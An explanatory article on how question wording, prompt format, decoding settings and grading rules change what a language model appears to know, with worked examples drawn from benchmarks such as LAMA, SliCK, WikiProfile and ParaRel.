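# How Wording, Language and Decoding Settings Change What a Language Model Appears to Know

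## How a model is tested for knowing a fact

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the documents. Many of the documents state facts, and the trained model can reproduce a good number of them. Researchers measure this ability with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents, search or other tools.

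To test whether a model knows a fact, the tester has to choose a question, a language, a prompt format, a way of turning the model's probabilities into words, and a rule for marking those words. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the conclusion, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

### From the fact to the prompt

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate their test with the fact that the British rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They define a fact as a proposition that links a subject, which the source text names first (here Oasis), to an object, which it names later (here the Boardwalk). Many questions can be asked about one fact, and a model may answer some of them and miss others.

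A test of knowledge needs suitable facts and correct reference answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a collection of factuality benchmarks, uses only facts that never change or questions that specify a date, and it requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so that models are likely to have seen the fact in training. It also keeps only questions that models still found hard, so its scores reflect knowledge of difficult facts rather than facts in general. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 questions, was created partly because OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers, which cause correct responses to be marked wrong. Calderon and colleagues checked the questions for their benchmark, WikiProfile, with a model connected to Google Search and removed a fact if any of its questions had several answers. This and other filters cut 5,000 candidate facts to 2,150.

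A direct question asks for the object of a fact (where did Oasis first play?), and a reverse question asks for the subject (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). Either type can stay close to the wording of the Wikipedia article or sound like something a person would type, and WikiProfile includes both wordings of each. Its questions are in English, so they test only what a model can produce when asked in English.

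The question then goes into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Calderon and colleagues add the instruction "Respond only with the answer to the question". They also test the model with a multiple-choice version that has four options, and with a version that gives it the opening of the Wikipedia article, typically about a hundred words, cut off just before the object, and asks it to finish the sentence. A model can complete the sentence about the Boardwalk and still fail the question on its own. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it when given such an opening, and they define recall as producing an encoded fact without that help.

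### From the prompt to an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, but a rarer one such as "Boardwalk" may be split into "Board" and "walk". The network turns the tokens into hidden states, lists of numbers that represent the text at each position, and each layer revises them. From the last hidden state, the network calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which gives how likely each token is to come next.

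*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) reports some of these probabilities for BERT-large, an early model that fills a blank in a sentence. Given "Adolphe Adam died in" followed by a blank, BERT-large assigned about 61 percent to Paris, the right answer, and 3 percent to the runner-up, London. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome just ahead of Florence, the right answer, with both at about 17 percent.

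A decoding rule turns such a distribution into words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would return Rome for Conti every time, and a tester would conclude that BERT-large does not know the fact. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and about one draw in six would give Florence. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities.

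Most answers run to several tokens. The model appends each chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

*P*(answer | question) = *P*(token 1 | question) × *P*(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable answer. In an invented example for the Oasis question, the model gives "King" a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "Board" 0.35. After "King" it divides its probability among several venues, the most likely of which gets 0.5, while after "Board" it gives "walk" a probability of 1. Greedy decoding starts with "King" and ends at a wrong answer with a total probability of 0.20, although "Boardwalk" had 0.35. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to doubt that any single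 generated answer can settle what a model knows.

Testers decode answers in different ways. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measures the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding. To look for knowledge that greedy decoding misses, it also draws 50 samples at temperature 1 and counts a fact as latent if at least one is right. Calderon and colleagues draw 16 answers to each question at temperature 1, eight with thinking, which is text the model generates before its final answer, and eight without.

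### From the answer to the verdict

A grader, which may be a person, a program or a second model, then compares the answer with the reference. The simplest program checks whether the two strings are identical, so it can easily mark a correct answer wrong. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Asked who owns the Paris metro station Villiers, a model might reply "RATP Group" where the reference reads "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The paper notes that a looser measure of string similarity does no better, because it rates the wrong answer "Paris" as closer to the reference. In earlier work by El Hamdani on legal questions, Mistral-7B's score rose from 7.8 to 60.1 percent once the grader accepted valid variants of the reference answers.

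El Hamdani and colleagues propose restricting the model's answers to names from a fixed list, so that exact matching does not reject a correct answer for its spelling. On their general-knowledge questions, this raised Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3 to 46.0 percent on F1, a score that penalises wrong and missing answers. Some of that gain probably comes from ruling out answers of the wrong kind rather than from avoiding spelling mismatches, because the list holds only objects of the relation in question.

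Many current tests use a second model as the grader, and the tester must decide which labels it can give. A rule for SimpleQA questions, which *Cortex* (2026) prints in full, labels answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Calderon and colleagues have a fourth label for answers that are right but less specific than the reference, such as "photographer" for a documentary photographer. They exclude these answers, refusals and answers that the grader cannot check from the question grade, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers.

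Suppose a model answers one question eight times, and three answers are correct, one is incorrect, two are partly correct and two are refusals. The question grade is 3/4, because only the correct and incorrect answers count. Dividing by all eight answers would give 3/8, which would fail the bar of one half that Calderon and colleagues set. The choice matters little in their data, where fewer than 5 percent of answers are neither correct nor incorrect, but it would matter more on a test where models often decline to answer. Calderon and colleagues also had a second model regrade 4,160 answers, and it agreed with the first on 98.2 percent.

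The last step is to decide from the grades whether the model knows the fact. Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it meets the threshold on all four questions about that fact, a direct question and a reverse question in two wordings each. Other researchers use less strict criteria.

### The fill-in-the-blank tests

The modern test grew out of a simpler one called LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues built in 2019 to find out whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. They wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". For each fact, they filled in the subject, blanked out the object and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words to fill the gap. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first. They used only single-token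 objects so that decoding settings would not affect the results.

On LAMA's largest set of relational facts, about 34,000 facts across 41 relations, BERT-large ranked the right word first in 32.3 percent of cases and among its top ten in around 60 percent. Scoring only the top-ranked word therefore leaves out much of the information about the answers in the model's probabilities.

Petroni and colleagues knew that a different template would have raised or lowered their scores for some relations, so they argued that the scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. They compared this to a database that stores a relation under the name "works-for" and returns nothing when a user types "is-working-for", even though it contains the fact.

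In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound on what a model knows. They collected new templates for each relation, some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, and others by translating an existing template into German and back. They ranked and weighted the templates on a separate set of facts, then ran them on LAMA. BERT-base, which is smaller than BERT-large, had scored 31.1 percent with the handwritten templates. It scored 34.1 percent with the best new template for each relation and 39.6 percent with a weighted combination of templates. When a fact counted if any template produced the right word, the score was 52.6 percent. Some tiny edits made a large difference. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for athletes' playing positions added 23 points.

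In one of their examples, BERT completed the handwritten template "DirectX is developed by" with a probability of about 35 percent for Intel and 11 percent for Microsoft, the right answer. With "DirectX is created by", Microsoft came first, so BERT's answer now counted as correct. Microsoft's probability was still about 11 percent, and it came first only because Intel's had dropped to 10 percent.

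A weakness of the lower-bound argument is that it counts correct guesses as knowledge. In LAMA, a program that always names the most common object for each relation scores 22.0 percent, because some answers are much more common than others. More than half of the people in the native-language relation, for example, speak French. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct object equal weight, the program's score fell to 2.2 percent and the gain from their weighted templates shrank to about four points. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, warns that automatic tuning can fit prompts to the distribution of answers in the test, so that part of the improvement comes from the prompt rather than the model.

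Lucky guesses can account for a large share of a score. *CLADE* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on picking the disease that a drug treats from five options. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article does not state, the model was right 25.1 percent of the time, while blind guessing would give 20 percent. A model that knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses on the rest would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, and setting this equal to 25.1 percent gives a *k* of about 6 percent. Any rule that accepts one success in many attempts, whether across 40 templates or 50 samples, makes it more likely that a lucky guess will be counted as knowledge. A score from a single prompt is a lower bound on what the model knows only after the tester has accounted for guessing.

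Fill-in-the-blank tests suited models like BERT, which use the text on both sides of a gap. Most later models predict the next token from the text before it, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate what these models recall. Researchers therefore moved to plain questions, such as those in WikiProfile and SimpleQA, but the results still depend on the prompt.

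### Accuracy, consistency and the single fact

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer to equivalent questions, whether or not that answer is right. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured both, using LAMA's facts and an average of nearly nine expert-checked wordings per relation. The program that always names the most common object is perfectly consistent but 23.1 percent accurate. BERT-large was 48.1 percent accurate when it could choose only among plausible objects, and it gave the same answer to two wordings of the same query 61.1 percent of the time.

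A model can also repeat the same answer to a question without knowing the correct one. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 7B multiple-choice questions about events after its release and sampled several answers to each. On one set of these questions, the model's most frequent choice made up 74 percent of the samples on average, while its accuracy was 34 percent. The accuracy is low partly because the researchers had removed questions that OLMo models could answer without the options, but the model was still consistent in its wrong answers.

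Neither number shows whether a model knows a particular fact. Calderon and colleagues compared success rates between their two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, which is reassuring for ranking models by average score. But the two wordings may succeed on different facts. Each could score 60 out of 100 with only 20 facts in common. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large got 29.5 percent of facts right under every wording and 65.7 percent under at least one. For the 36 percent it got right under some wordings but not others, the result depends on which wording the tester picks.

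One response is to include the test conditions in the claim. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) defines factual accessibility as a model producing an accepted answer under a specified question, conversation history, serving set-up and grading rule. Its experiments include a fact only after the model has answered two wordings of the question correctly, and it adds that a claim about what the model represents internally needs separate evidence. This careful definition leaves open whether, when a fact passes under one set of conditions and fails under another, the test has missed something the model knows or the model's knowledge is itself partial. Sometimes the test is at fault, as when a grader rejects the correct answer "RATP Group", and a better grader would fix the error. The DirectX case looks different. A model that gives Microsoft a probability of 11 percent under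 both wordings may have no settled knowledge for a better test to uncover, only a weak association that produces the right answer when the competing answers are even less likely.

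## Rules for calling a fact known

Zorik Gekhman of the Technion in Israel is an author of three of the most carefully defined rules for deciding from graded answers whether a model knows a fact. The rules give different results on the same data because each serves a different purpose.

The table below gives invented results for four facts about a band: where it first played, who played bass, who produced its first album and which studio it used. Each number is the share of correct answers. In the priming column, the model reads the opening of the band's Wikipedia article before answering. The last four columns follow WikiProfile's direct and reverse questions, each in the article's wording and in natural wording.

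| Fact | Greedy, 10 prompts | Sampled, 160 answers | Priming, better of two tests | Direct, source wording | Direct, natural wording | Reverse, source wording | Reverse, natural wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Bassist | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Producer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Studio | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

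### The SliCK categories

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, needed to identify which training examples would be new to a model. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), takes one question about a fact and measures how often the model answers it correctly. They ran it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions. To get short answers, they put four solved examples before each question (few-shot prompting). For example, the prompt lists four other people with their occupations before the question "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?"

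The choice of examples affects the answer, so they drew ten random sets of four. With each set they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. A single question therefore cost 170 answers, and the whole dataset more than 15 million. The results place each question in one of four categories:

- HighlyKnown: all ten greedy answers are right.
- MaybeKnown: some greedy answers are right, but not all.
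- WeaklyKnown: no greedy answer is right, but at least one sample is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

PaLM 2-S always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, so that fact is HighlyKnown. Its greedy answers for the capital of Toledo District included both Belmopan and the correct Punta Gorda, so that fact is MaybeKnown. Under greedy decoding, it called the journalist Scott McGrew a film director or an actor, and it answered "journalist" only when sampling, so that fact is WeaklyKnown. In the invented table, the venue is HighlyKnown, the bassist MaybeKnown, the producer WeaklyKnown and the studio Unknown.

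The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Of these, 24 percent were HighlyKnown, 23 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 36 percent Unknown. PaLM 2-S therefore knew 24 percent of the facts if only HighlyKnown counts, 47 percent if one right greedy answer is enough, and 64 percent if one right sample is enough. Gekhman and colleagues chose the loosest rule because they reasoned that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact.

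That reasoning is weak where answers are easy to guess. Fewer than 5 percent of the training questions asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53 percent of those asking where someone was born. PaLM 2-S may well have learned more about countries, but there are also far fewer countries than towns to choose from. A model with a 1 percent chance of guessing the right answer has about an 80 percent chance of guessing it at least once in 160 independent samples. WeaklyKnown therefore includes both facts the model has partly learned and lucky guesses.

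The grader can also understate what the model knows, because it accepts only exact matches. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were either broader or narrower than the reference answer. One mistaken rejection among the ten greedy answers is enough to keep a fact out of HighlyKnown. The method also never rewords the question. The ten prompts differ only in their solved examples, so the model may still get a HighlyKnown fact wrong when the question is worded differently.

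The Unknown label has stronger support. After Gekhman and colleagues trained the model further on other facts, it could still answer at most 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions. They compared their method with one that shows the model the correct answer, asks whether it is true and treats low-scoring facts as unknown. When both methods labelled the same number of facts unknown, the model later answered many more of those picked by the true-or-false method. Using fewer than ten prompts also let more answerable questions into the Unknown group. These checks are indirect, but nobody has an independent record of what a model knows to compare the labels with.

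Researchers still use the categories in 2026. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) says that abstention training builds on tests like SliCK. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, apply SliCK to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Their main experiments keep only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, to compare two clearly separated groups. If the shares were the same as in 2024, this would exclude the 40 percent of facts whose classification as known or unknown depends on where the tester sets the cutoff.

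### The score K

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) instead looks at how a model ranks possible answers, whether or not it would generate them. For the capital of France, the tester collects different wordings of the question, different forms of the right answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and plausible wrong answers of the same type, such as London. A scoring function *S* then uses the model to give each answer a number. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

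The score for one wording *q* is the share of pairs, each made up of a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, in which the right answer scores higher:

*K*(*q*) = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) ÷ (number of all pairs)

The score for the fact is the average over all wordings:

*K* = (*K*(*q*₁) + *K*(*q*₂) + … + *K*(*q*ₙ)) ÷ *n*

Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge perfect when *K* equals 1, meaning that every right answer ranks above every wrong one under every wording. A scorer that ranks answers at random would get a *K* of 0.5 on average.

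To apply this to the band, suppose that each fact has one right answer and four wrong ones. Suppose also that the direct grades in the table are the model's probabilities, and that we use these as the scores. The venue and the bassist both get a *K* of 1, because an answer with more than half of the probability must outrank all the others. For the producer, the model gives the right name a probability of 0.25 under the source wording and the wrong names 0.35, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. The right name beats three of the four, so *K*(*q*) is 0.75. Under the natural wording, the right name has 0.125 and the wrong ones 0.40, 0.275, 0.11 and 0.09, so *K*(*q*) is 0.5. The average is 0.625, not much better than chance. The right studio has a tiny probability, lower than that of any wrong one, so its *K* is 0.

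*K* does not depend on a decoding setting, and it works with any scoring function. A tester can therefore compare a model's output probabilities with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. A probe might rank the right studio first and raise *K* from 0 to 1. Gekhman and colleagues designed *K* for this comparison. They define hidden knowledge as the case where an internal scorer ranks answers better than any scorer limited to the model's output probabilities.

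A model can have a high *K* for a question and still answer it wrongly most of the time. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, *K* is 1, yet 60 percent of sampled answers will be wrong. The score also depends on which wrong answers are compared. Adding 96 absurd names to the list of producers would raise the score for the source wording from 0.75 to 0.99. To avoid such easy comparisons, Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from 1,000 samples of the model's own output for each question. On average, the samples for 64 percent of questions did not include the reference answer, so they added it by hand.

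Answer length can also matter, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. "New York City" may score below a short wrong answer even when "NYC" ranks first. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a version of the score that corrects for length. Their definition averages over wordings, but their experiment used a single wording for each of about 1,700 questions because sampling and grading so many answers took a lot of computation.

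### The WikiProfile rule

Calderon and colleagues wanted to test commercial models whose internal activations outsiders cannot see, so their definitions use only the models' answers. WikiProfile has ten questions for each of its 2,150 facts: two priming questions, four direct and reverse questions, and multiple-choice versions of those four. They asked every question to 13 models, ranging from a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They collected eight answers per question with thinking on and eight with it off, for a total of about 4.5 million answers.

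One of their facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. The priming text names three founding members and breaks off at "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. Models trained as chatbots sometimes continue such a sentence sensibly without giving the missing name, so the other priming question gives the same text and then asks directly for the bassist.

With *g*(*q*) for the question grade, the two definitions are:

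- Encoded: *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two priming questions.
- Known: *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four direct and reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues deliberately define storing a fact and knowing it differently. They argue that one success in a familiar context is enough to show that the model has stored the fact, but that a model that knows the fact should still get it right when the wording or direction of the question changes.

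Combining the two definitions, with and without thinking, gives five profiles. An encoding failure is a fact that the model has not encoded and does not know. An encoded fact counts as direct recall if the model knows it without thinking, recall with thinking if the model knows it only with thinking, and a recall failure if the model does not know it even with thinking. The last profile, inference without encoding, covers facts that the model gets right only with thinking although it failed both priming questions, perhaps by working them out from other facts. The priming questions always run without thinking so that such reasoning is not counted as encoding. Fewer than 0.5 percent of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, so the priming questions seem to miss little that a model can readily answer.

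Of the four facts about the band, only the bassist is known. The venue is encoded, but the model fails when given the venue and asked for the band. The studio is also encoded, but the model never names it without the priming text, and the producer is not encoded.

The profiles are useful because they suggest different remedies. A model with many encoding failures may need more data or parameters, while one with many recall failures needs better access to what it has stored. But the profiles depend on the threshold chosen for knowing a fact. When Calderon and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.99, which allows no mistakes in eight answers, the share of facts counted as directly recalled by Gemini 3 Pro fell from 72.2 to 52.9 percent.

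Eight answers also give only a rough estimate of each grade, which is a problem for facts close to the bar. Suppose a model would answer each of the four questions correctly 60 percent of the time. It has about a 59 percent chance of getting at least five of eight right on any one question, but only about a 12 percent chance of doing so on all four. Chance has the opposite effect on encoding. A model that is right 40 percent of the time on both priming questions still has about a 32 percent chance of passing at least one. For borderline facts, chance therefore makes encoding look more common and knowledge rarer than they are, which widens the measured gap between the two. It cannot explain the whole gap that Calderon and colleagues report, since the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts when the bar for encoding is 0.99.

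A reverse question also may not test the same fact. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so the question in WikiProfile also names the director, Paola Cortellesi. The clue changes the difficulty, and a model might find the film through the director alone. And for someone who only wants to know where a band first played, a model that always names the right venue knows enough, even if it fails the reverse question.

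*Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a more flexible rule for choosing training data. It counts a claim as consistently recalled if enough test questions produce answers that support it and few enough produce answers that contradict it. If the rule requires at least two supporting questions and allows at most one contradiction, the venue fails, assuming that the wrong answers to the reverse questions name other bands. If it allows two contradictions, the venue passes. SliCK's broad reading sets no limit on contradictions, so one right answer is enough even with 169 wrong ones.

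The next table puts the verdicts on the band side by side.

| Fact | SliCK category | *K*, from probabilities | WikiProfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | HighlyKnown | 1 | Encoded, not known |
| Bassist | MaybeKnown | 1 | Encoded and known |
| Producer | WeaklyKnown | 0.625 | Neither |
| Studio | Unknown | 0 | Encoded, not known |

The model knows only the venue if just HighlyKnown facts count, and only the bassist under the WikiProfile rule. The more generous standards also give different results. The producer counts as known under SliCK's broad reading but is not encoded, while the studio is encoded but falls in SliCK's Unknown category.

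### Knowledge and belief in philosophy

Philosophers have long argued about what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn five of their definitions into conditions that a language model could meet:

- Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but a belief has to fit with other beliefs. A model would need high confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and no confidence in anything that contradicts it.
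- Nozick also requires a justification. For a model, this could be a sound chain of reasoning or a training document that states the fact.
- Zagzebski requires that the belief come from intellectual virtue, so a model would have to arrive at it by aiming at the truth.
- Austin's definition is practical. A known fact is one that leads to other correct and relevant predictions.
- Williamson treats knowledge as a basic concept that nothing simpler can explain. Fierro and colleagues translate this as the fact being in the model's "knowledge bank", and they advise against using it, since on the simplest reading a model would know whatever it outputs.

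They tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not know the fact by Sartwell's definition. It does by Nozick's, because its step-by-step explanation correctly says that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features. It also does by Austin's, because the belief that mammals do not lay eggs leads to correct predictions in most cases. The contradiction is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because many people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning mammals in general.

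Experts do not agree on a definition of knowledge either. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Zagzebski's definition did best overall, with 62 percent of philosophers and 57 percent of computer scientists in favour, but it depends on intellectual virtue, and nobody has a good test for that in a language model. Only 11 percent of the philosophers thought that current models know things, compared with 34 percent of the computer scientists.

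Sartwell's and Nozick's definitions both exclude lucky guesses, which SliCK's WeaklyKnown category lets in. The score *K* is close to what Fierro and colleagues mean by confidence, which they measure relative to the alternatives. WikiProfile adds some of the coherence that Sartwell requires, across wordings and directions. None of the three rules tests what follows from a fact. A model could pass all three on the fact that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami and still give the wrong city when asked where he lives.

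Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, focus on belief instead of knowledge. They propose four standards for calling a pattern in a model's internal activations a belief. The pattern should be accurate on questions where the model can be expected to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that rewording does not change it. It should be uniform, meaning the same method can read it on different subjects. And the model should use it to produce its output, so that altering the pattern alters the answers.

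They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough, because other properties can look like truth. For example, a pattern that marks what most Westerners believe would be coherent and also accurate on ordinary test questions. The standard of use matters most for *K*, because a probe may rank answers correctly with information that plays no part in the model's own answers. A high *K* from that probe would then be weak evidence of what the model believes.

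Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree. On this view, if a model gets a fact right under some wordings and wrong under others, there need not be a hidden yes-or-no answer to whether it knows that fact. The less coherent its answers are, the less useful it is to speak of a belief at all.

More recent work also avoids relying on a single answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites the four standards and examines whether the reasons a model gives for a decision match the pattern of its choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity and each prompt as an imperfect measurement of it. For the most capable models, one such quantity per case was enough to reconstruct the responses to 16 different prompts with an AUC above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those prompts asked for judgments and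 decisions, so the result may not carry over to recalling names and places. If it does, the bassist's grades of 0.625 and 0.75 could be noisy measurements of one belief. The venue answers, which were all correct for direct questions but mostly wrong for reverse ones, are harder to explain this way unless reverse questions are a poor measure of what the model believes.

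## Changes of wording

Paraphrases are questions that differ in wording but share a meaning and a correct answer, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Where was Oasis's first show?" A model that knows the fact should get both right. How often models appear to fail depends heavily on whether researchers compare average scores or individual answers.

### ParaRel

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used ParaRel, a test with 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, to measure BERT-large's consistency. For example, the templates for a television series and its network include "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]". Elazar and colleagues started with LAMA's handwritten templates, added the correct paraphrases from a set that Jiang and colleagues had collected automatically, and added more from Wikipedia and their own knowledge of English. Graduate students then checked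 156 of the paraphrases and agreed that 95.5 percent kept the meaning.

The test compares the model's answers in pairs. A fact with *n* wordings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and its consistency is the share of pairs in which both answers are the same:

consistency = (number of pairs with the same answer) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Suppose a model completes five sentences about the series *Homeland*, four times with Showtime and once with NBC. Six of the ten pairs of answers agree, so the consistency is 60 percent. One different answer in five lowers the score by 40 points, so a score of around 60 percent can still mean that most wordings produce the same answer.

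BERT-large had the highest consistency, at 61.1 percent, and the small model ALBERT-base had the lowest, at 49.8 percent. Consistency varied more by relation than by model. BERT-large scored 92 percent on capital cities but only 44 percent on who owns what. It was also more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one wording (65.2 percent) than on facts that it never got right (48.1 percent). Some of its answers changed drastically with the wording. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar.

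Elazar and colleagues also tried to train BERT-base to be more consistent. They gave it several wordings of the same query and penalised differences between the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For each pair of wordings, the penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, taken in both directions. The total training loss was

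*L* = λ*L*(consistency) + *L*(fill-in-the-blank)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and the second term is BERT's ordinary training objective. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent, and the share of facts that the model got right under every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2 percent.

Much of that improvement did not come from the penalty, since the same training with only the ordinary objective raised the two figures to 60.9 and 30.9 percent. With the penalty alone, consistency reached 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent, because a model can satisfy the penalty by giving the same wrong answer every time. The trained model did no better than the original on a separate test with paraphrased reading-comprehension questions.

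### Larger models and models that look things up

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on newer models. They first removed facts that appeared more than once with the same subject and relation. For example, the original data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, so a model could give two correct answers and be counted as inconsistent. The cleaned version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

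| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Atlas-base, with documents | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Atlas-large, with documents | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger raised its consistency by only four points. Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves Wikipedia passages before it answers, was more consistent than any LLaMA model. Atlas-base's consistency fell to 0.60 without the passages, but its developers had not trained it to answer without them. Even with the passages, Atlas-large got fewer than half of the facts right under every wording.

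Part of the remaining inconsistency comes from the test. ParaRel* includes both Glasgow and Scotland as possible birthplaces, and a model that gives one and then the other counts as inconsistent even though both may be true. Some templates are also bad English, such as one that uses "expired at" for where the painter Anne Redpath died. Hagström and colleagues found that awkward templates and overlapping answers affected the consistency scores. Names that contain the answer also affected them, because a model can say that Nokia makes the Nokia N9 by repeating part of the product's name.

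### Rephrased questions

More recent studies use ordinary questions instead of sentence templates. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question several times and used deterministic decoding so that random sampling would not change the answers. For the factual questions, they graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across the rewordings.

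The table gives their results for four OpenAI models on SimpleQA, in percent. "Lost" is the share of originally correct answers that were no longer correct under the majority grade. "Gained" is the share of the other answers that became correct.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, majority | Lost | Gained | Correct under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 25.0 |
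| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 41.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

GPT-4.1's score hardly changed, although whether it answered correctly changed for nearly 9 percent of the 1,040 questions. It missed about 45 that it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered about 46 that it had previously missed.

Faghih and colleagues report a higher figure for the same model and questions, a mismatch rate of 13.9 percent that also includes cases where GPT-4.1 switched between a wrong answer and no answer. Those switches matter to a user, but they don't affect whether the model counts as knowing the fact. They account for much of the mismatch in weaker models. GPT-4o, for example, declined to answer 55.8 percent of the original questions and 65.6 percent of the reworded ones by majority grade, so many of its lost answers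 may have turned into refusals.

With thinking, the Qwen 3 models were more consistent on average across all four sets of questions, but the three largest were less consistent on SimpleQA. The mismatch rate of the largest, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent on SimpleQA. Since that model answers only about 4 percent of those questions correctly, most of the changes must be between wrong answers and refusals.

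Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have knowledge that a question's original wording fails to bring out. They asked each model to write its own paraphrases of a question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers, but most of the six also attempted many more questions. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent correct and from 39.5 to 68.2 percent incorrect, which looks more like guessing than recovered knowledge. The result for GPT-4.1 is more convincing, because its correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent while its incorrect answers stayed at about 50 percent.

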